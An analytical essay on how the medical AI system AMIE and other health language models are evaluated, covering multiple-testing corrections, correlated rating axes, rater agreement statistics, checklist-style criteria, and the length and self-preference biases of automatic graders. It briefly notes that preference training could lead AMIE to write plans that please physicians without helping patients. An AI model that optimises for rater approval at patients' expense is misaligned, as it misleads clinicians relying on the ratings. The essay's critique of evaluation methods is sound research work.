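The referee who asked about the British guidelines also worried about the very large number of p-values in the article. If a study makes 45 comparisons and there are no real differences, about two will still be significant at the usual 5% level. Palepu and colleagues responded with a table of all 45 tests of management plans, covering 15 axes at each of three visits. They had corrected the p-values with a method that aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results on average.

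Before the correction for multiple testing, 29 of the results were significant, and afterwards 26 were. All 26 favoured AMIE, and perhaps one is a false positive. Xing also thinks the correction was done properly, so multiple testing can't explain AMIE's lead.

While preparing the table, the team found a software error that had affected five of the 45 tests. After they fixed it, two of the five were no longer significant. One was follow-up recommendations at the second visit, where the correct p-value is 0.30, so the published value of below 0.001 apparently came from the error. The table also explains the other inconsistent p-value, because the PCPs scored 78%, not the published 87%, on whether treatments at the first visit followed the guidelines.

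The next table groups the 45 tests by what they measured. The last two columns give the lowest and highest scores across visits, with tests and treatments combined where both apply.

| What specialists judged | Tests | AMIE significantly ahead | AMIE's scores | PCPs' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 3 | 3 | 95–98% | 72–81% |
| Appropriate investigations or treatments recommended | 6 | 5 | 83–94% | 62–79% |
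| Precise enough | 6 | 6 | 95–99% | 62–87% |
| In line with guidelines | 6 | 6 | 91–97% | 75–82% |
| Refers to guidelines | 6 | 4 | 98–100% | 86–94% |
| Inappropriate investigations or treatments avoided | 6 | 1 | 88–99% | 82–92% |
| Free of significant error | 3 | 1 | 96–98% | 89–91% |
| No unjustified conflict with guidelines | 3 | 0 | 85–88% | 81–83% |
| Applicable guidelines chosen | 3 | 0 | 91–92% | 87–94% |
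| Follow-up appropriate | 3 | 0 | 99–100% | 95–100% |

AMIE was significantly ahead on 21 of the 24 tests of whether a plan included the right things, gave enough detail, and followed or cited guidelines. It was ahead on only two of the 12 tests of whether a plan avoided errors, inappropriate care or conflicts with guidelines. These results largely support Jacko's view that many of the gains were in precision and completeness rather than clinical correctness.

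However, she may slightly understate the difference. The PCPs left out appropriate treatments far more often than AMIE did, and that is a clinical failing. They also made few outright errors, so AMIE had less room to do better on those axes.

### Axes that move together

In the first AMIE study, specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 axes. The axes overlap because Tu and colleagues took them from several sources that cover similar skills, so these are not 30 separate findings. There may also be a halo effect, in which a specialist who is impressed by a consultation gives it high scores for empathy, clarity and history-taking without considering each one separately.

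The effect of this overlap depends on the average correlation *r* between the axes. If there are *n* axes, their average score is about as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of axes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 32 axes, the effective number of independent axes is about 4.4 if the correlation between them is 0.2, and just under two if it is 0.5. The individual ratings would show the actual correlation.

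The patient actors' 26 axes probably overlap even more. Specialists used a single scale to rate how well the doctor built a relationship with the patient. For the actors, Tu and colleagues split the same skill into separate questions, such as whether the doctor used appropriate language and showed interest in the patient as a person. A doctor who seems warm can therefore get higher ratings on several axes at once.

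One feature, such as longer and more careful replies, could account for most of AMIE's 30 wins, so the number of wins doesn't show how broad its advantage was. This doesn't mean that AMIE's lead was due to chance.

### Why high agreement can't rule out a shared bias

When a specialist compares AMIE with a PCP, her rating reflects the real difference in quality, any preference she shares with other specialists, and her individual error. Agreement statistics can reveal individual errors because these make specialists differ. A shared preference, such as one for long and orderly plans, shifts all their ratings in the same direction, so it doesn't show up as disagreement.

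A shared liking for orderly plans can even raise Randolph's κ, which goes up when more of the ratings favour the model. Suppose AMIE and the PCPs are equally good, and independent raters call AMIE "at least as good" in 75% of cases, counting ties. If the shared liking raises that share to 95%, κ rises from 0.25 to 0.81, even though the plans are medically no better.

Fleiss' κ corrects for the higher base rate, but a shared bias can inflate it too. If every specialist prefers the longer plan, they will all choose the PCP's whenever the PCP wrote more, and Fleiss' κ will be 1 even if none of them considered the medical quality.

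Palepu and colleagues trained AMIE partly on pairs of responses, using feedback from people and from AI about which response was better. If physicians tend to like a certain kind of plan, this training could teach AMIE to write that kind of plan whether or not it helps patients.

High agreement also doesn't show that the axes measure good care, because physicians could consistently apply axes that reward the wrong things. A referee objected that the axes for management reasoning had no external validation. Palepu and colleagues agreed, and hoped that the new agreement scores would help put the axes' value and limitations in context. Singhal and colleagues likewise admit that the Med-PaLM form isn't formally validated, then note that agreement was high.

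Raters can also all miss the same errors because of what the researchers show them. The specialists rated only the conversations and the written answers, so even perfect agreement among them couldn't have revealed errors in AMIE's intermediate reasoning. In one example of that reasoning, about a patient with depression, a referee noticed advice to teach the patient the symptoms of heart attack and stroke. The researchers agreed that this was irrelevant but noted that it didn't appear in the final plan. The referee asked how often such errors occur, and argued that even if flawed reasoning sometimes produces a correct plan, it will sometimes produce a wrong one. The researchers replied that finding out how often the errors occur would require experts to read at least 1,200 lengthy records.

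Raters' shared preferences have less effect on tests with an answer key. The disease management study included one such test, RxQA, which has 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, so long or polite answers earn no extra credit. AMIE did significantly better than the PCPs on the harder questions and about the same on the easier ones.

A referee pointed out that Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE, had also generated the questions, which might therefore be skewed towards ones it could answer. The team replied that they had removed questions the model could answer without the drug information. Pharmacists had then revised the rest and chosen the correct answers without seeing the model's choices. Models from other companies also scored higher than the unmodified Gemini 1.5 Flash, which makes a large bias towards Google's models unlikely.

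On the half of RxQA that the team could share with other companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a newer version of AMIE both scored 76.3% when they could consult drug labels. Xing suggests from results like this that AMIE's advantage may come from general progress in AI rather than from its medical design. That affects how much credit AMIE's designers deserve, but it doesn't change whether the system knows more about medicines than the PCPs did, so at least part of its lead probably reflects medical knowledge. However, choosing the right dose from a list is easier than deciding whether a particular patient should take the drug.

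## Would narrower questions or automatic graders give more reliable ratings?

A specialist who rates whether a management plan is appropriate has to decide what the plan should contain and how serious each omission is. Another specialist may decide differently. Narrower questions leave fewer of these decisions to the rater. Automatic graders, which are language models that score outputs in place of people, can rate thousands of answers at little cost. Both can make ratings more consistent, but the ratings can still share a bias.

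### Splitting a broad question

In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), Mallinar and colleagues at Google split broad rating scales into specific yes-or-no questions and kept only those relevant to each query. This significantly improved agreement between raters, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

Suppose a 70-year-old man with a painful knee asks whether he can take ibuprofen. He takes lisinopril for his blood pressure, and a blood test shows a creatinine level of 1.9 mg/dL, a sign that his kidneys are working poorly. The model replies: "Avoid ibuprofen, because it could damage your kidneys further. Paracetamol is safer." Asked how appropriate this is on a five-point scale, one physician gives it a 4 because the main advice is right. Another gives it a 2 because it leaves out the dose and the risk of combining ibuprofen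 with lisinopril. They would probably agree on narrower questions:

| Does the answer... | Verdict |
|---|---|
| give his creatinine level as 1.9 mg/dL? | No |
| explain that ibuprofen could harm his kidneys? | Yes |
| warn about combining ibuprofen with lisinopril? | No |
| suggest a safer painkiller? | Yes |
| state the maximum daily dose of that painkiller? | No |
| avoid recommending ibuprofen or a similar drug? | Yes |

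The list follows rules from *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tell a model to write criteria that name actual values, test reasoning as well as facts, and check for dangerous advice.

The physicians now agree on every question, but they still disagree about how much the missing dose matters. Whoever writes the list decides how much it affects the score by choosing the questions and their weights. The answer scores 50% on these six questions, but it would score 75% without the ones on creatinine and lisinopril. Agreement therefore improves partly because the physicians rating the answer no longer make that decision, and agreement statistics don't measure disagreement about which questions to include or how to weight them.

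Irrelevant questions can also inflate agreement. For example, every physician would agree that an answer doesn't mention pregnancy when pregnancy is irrelevant. If raters agree on 80% of the relevant questions, adding an equal number of irrelevant ones on which they all agree raises overall agreement to 90%. Keeping only the relevant questions, as Mallinar and colleagues did, helps prevent this.

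Broad questions can produce low agreement. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals rated a maternal health assistant's answers on three-point scales. Their agreement was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication quality, measured by a version of Cohen's κ that counts larger differences more heavily.

The AMIE studies give mixed evidence. In the disease management study, the average Randolph's κ was 0.99 on the ten yes-or-no axes and 0.88 on the other 36. But Liévin and colleagues counted ties in AMIE's favour, and ties are more common with only two options. Suppose AMIE and the PCPs are equally good and each passes a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. AMIE does worse in 9% of comparisons, and the expected κ is 0.67 even if the raters' verdicts are unrelated. If those raters instead use three grades equally often, AMIE does worse in a third of comparisons, and the expected κ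 is 0.11. In the first AMIE study, yes-or-no axes had κ values of 0.64 to 0.85, no better than the five-point ratings of how well the doctor explained things.

### HealthBench: physicians split on more than a fifth of verdicts

OpenAI used yes-or-no criteria on a much larger scale in HealthBench (2025), a test of how models respond in health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 alone grades each response against these criteria, and OpenAI checked its grades against physicians' grades.

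In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the physicians' verdicts from that check, a total of 60,896 by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consisted of one response and one criterion. Nearly all the cases had two raters, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

The physicians judged the criterion met in 77% of ratings. If every case is treated as having two raters, Randolph's κ is about 0.55 and Fleiss' κ is about 0.36. The Fleiss' κ is close to the minimum of 0.35 implied for Med-PaLM 2's broad question about scientific consensus, if the researchers counted two categories there. The responses were different, so this doesn't compare the formats directly, but it shows that a yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee high agreement.

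These figures cover only 34 of HealthBench's criteria, which had to be fairly general because physicians applied them to many different conversations. Deciding whether a response sought enough context, for example, takes more judgement than checking whether it gave a creatinine level of 1.9. Physicians may agree more on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation, but the published agreement data don't cover those.

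Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better criteria alone won't raise agreement much, because differences between the 34 criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced slightly more disagreement. However, the physicians didn't judge the same responses with both broad and narrow criteria, so the analysis doesn't contradict the improvement that Mallinar and colleagues found.

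They also attribute 81.8% of the variation in the verdicts to individual cases and call it noise. That overstates the noise, because the figure includes real differences in quality that both physicians recognized. By a rough calculation from Fleiss' κ, about 36% of the variation is shared between physicians, and differences between criteria account for less than half of that.

The physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Describing the patient and the clinic more fully might therefore improve agreement as much as rewriting the questions. It might also have helped in the g-AMIE study, where supervisors and raters may have pictured different clinics.

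GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other; both rates ranged from 55% to 75%. It scored 0.709 overall on macro F1, which gives equal weight to detecting met and unmet criteria. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 therefore did more than repeat the most common verdict, but matching physicians is a modest standard because they often disagree with each other.

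Agreement between models and clinicians also depends on the task. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automatic graders in healthcare, describes one that rated summaries of patient records. Its ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of clinicians, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. A grader can check a summary against the patient's record, but advice to a patient often has no such source.

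### A newer model outscored the AMIE that physicians tested

In the first AMIE study, AMIE itself served as the automatic grader and predicted the specialists' median ranking about as well as individual specialists did. Liévin and colleagues also used automatic graders to choose AMIE's design and to compare versions of the system.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare management plans from different designs of AMIE with reference plans for 20 practice scenarios. The grader preferred AMIE's plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the design. The researchers acknowledge that such graders tend to favour long answers and text written by models, but they still used the results, along with clinicians' views on five samples, to choose the best design. Two of the nine questions were about which plan was more detailed, so this process may have contributed to the precision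 that specialists later rated highly.

After a referee asked in the study's peer review file how much of AMIE's ability came from its newer base model, the researchers compared 12 versions, combining three models with four set-ups. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient in all 100 scenarios and then graded the conversations and plans. No physicians took part. The table shows, for some of the axes, the share of the 300 visits that the grader rated favourably.

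| Axis | Plain Gemini 1.5 Flash | AMIE as tested by physicians | Plain Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash with AMIE's full set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management plan appropriate | 77.7% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Weighs treatment options | 60.3% | 65.7% | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Adjusts plan over time | 67.0% | 73.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct or close | 87.7% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
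| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Asks about medical history | 94.0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

With only a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash outscored the physician-tested AMIE on 24 of the 25 axes. It trailed only on asking about medical history, by one visit in 300. AMIE's medical training seems to have improved its history-taking but worsened its management plans, which scored below those of the older model it was built on. AMIE's extra components helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much less than they helped the older model.

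The result is hard to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Flash was the patient, the grader and the model that came out ahead. It could have had an advantage from being graded by the same model, or from talking to a patient played by that model. The specialists approved AMIE's overall plan in 95% to 98% of scenarios, depending on the visit, but the grader approved it at only 72.3% of visits, even with neutral ratings counted as favourable. The simulated conversations may have gone worse than those with actors, or the grader may have been stricter. Either way, plain Gemini 2.5 Flash's 95.0% doesn't mean that physicians would approve 95% of its plans.

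The RxQA test of questions about medicines gives some evidence that doesn't depend on a grader. Without references, plain Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 65.5% of the questions based on US drug labels correctly, compared with 59.0% for the physician-tested AMIE. AMIE was at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed questions that its base model could answer without references. When both could consult the drug labels, the gap was smaller, with Gemini at 74.8% and AMIE at 72.0%. The newer Gemini model is probably better, but its lead on this test is smaller than the automatic grades for management would suggest.

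Specialists' ratings of AMIE are evidence about the version they tested, but may soon be weak evidence about the system a hospital could use. By the time the article came out in 2026, the researchers had already found a plain model that seemed better. A newer model may also make different mistakes, so a hospital can't assume it is at least as safe. Because the specialists approved nearly all of AMIE's plans, another physician panel using the same scale would have little room to record an improvement.

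The PCPs' consultations stay useful for longer, because Google could have a small panel rate them again alongside those of each new version of AMIE, with some harder scenarios added. An automatic grader could screen versions between panel ratings if researchers regularly checked it against the panel.

### Graders' preference for long answers and their own

Models differ widely in how much they favour long answers. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of evaluation in global health, found that with each standard step in length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20 for both human raters and GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. The models also penalised irrelevant content less than missing content, which favours a system that writes long plans.

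A longer answer may deserve its higher score, so these figures can't all be attributed to bias. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found stronger evidence of bias when they paired long answers with unrelated questions and the answers still received high scores. But *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports little sign of length bias, though its analysis was exploratory. HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

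Automatic graders also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians and then each rank all eight answers. To separate bias from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

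Hiding the models' names didn't prevent this bias. Revealing them reduced it slightly, so the graders were probably responding to style or reasoning rather than to a name. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. The physician review of these answers was incomplete, so the results show that the graders disagreed in a consistent direction but don't establish whose ranking was medically right.

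Yes-or-no criteria reduce this problem but don't solve it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested graders on criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether code passed a test. Most graders were still more likely to miss failures in their own output than in the output of unrelated models. The bias was much weaker than when graders chose between two answers, and combining several models' judgments weakened it further.

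On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared each grader with the majority verdict of five models. GPT-5 gave its own answers about four extra points out of 100, and the most biased grader gave its own nearly 11. Biases of that size could explain many of plain Gemini 2.5 Flash's 24 leads over AMIE, but nine of those leads are larger than ten points, and the lead for the management plan is 23 points. This comparison is approximate because the tasks and models were different.

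A grader that agrees with physicians on average can also make serious mistakes. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested freely downloadable models as graders on German clinical text. The graders differed most from the experts on cases where the experts were unanimous, so disagreement among the experts doesn't explain those differences. Replacing the experts with a grader reversed the winner in 41.7% of paired comparisons and left 10% of major or critical errors undetected. More detailed instructions for each criterion reduced most models' agreement with the experts, so a change that helps physicians may not help an automatic grader.

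### What a checklist can miss

A list of narrow questions works best when physicians know in advance what a good answer should contain. They can easily check whether a plan states a dose, and if it doesn't, they know what to fix. But a plan could meet every criterion by ordering every test on the list, at great expense to the patient. It could also include the advice to go to hospital tonight, but only after two pages about diet. A physician reading the whole plan would probably object to either problem.

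Authors can add questions that penalize unnecessary tests or badly organized advice. These lengthen the list and bring back some of the judgement it was meant to remove, since physicians may disagree about which tests are unnecessary. Automatic graders may not handle such questions well either. Pombal and colleagues found that graders favored their own answers more strongly on criteria that penalize faults, and on communication and emergency referrals, than on criteria for accuracy.

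Adding up separate scores can also make large differences look small. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the graders scored each answer on five criteria and then ranked the answers by overall clinical judgement. The lowest-ranked model earned about 66% of the available points, although its answers usually ranked near the bottom.

Medical schools deal with this trade-off by using both methods. Examiners in OSCEs fill in a checklist for the case and also give an overall assessment, as Liévin and colleagues note. Studies of medical models could do the same, with narrow questions about doses, warnings and known dangers, and an overall rating from several physicians. The physicians will probably agree less on the overall rating, but it lets them record faults that nobody foresaw when writing the narrow questions.
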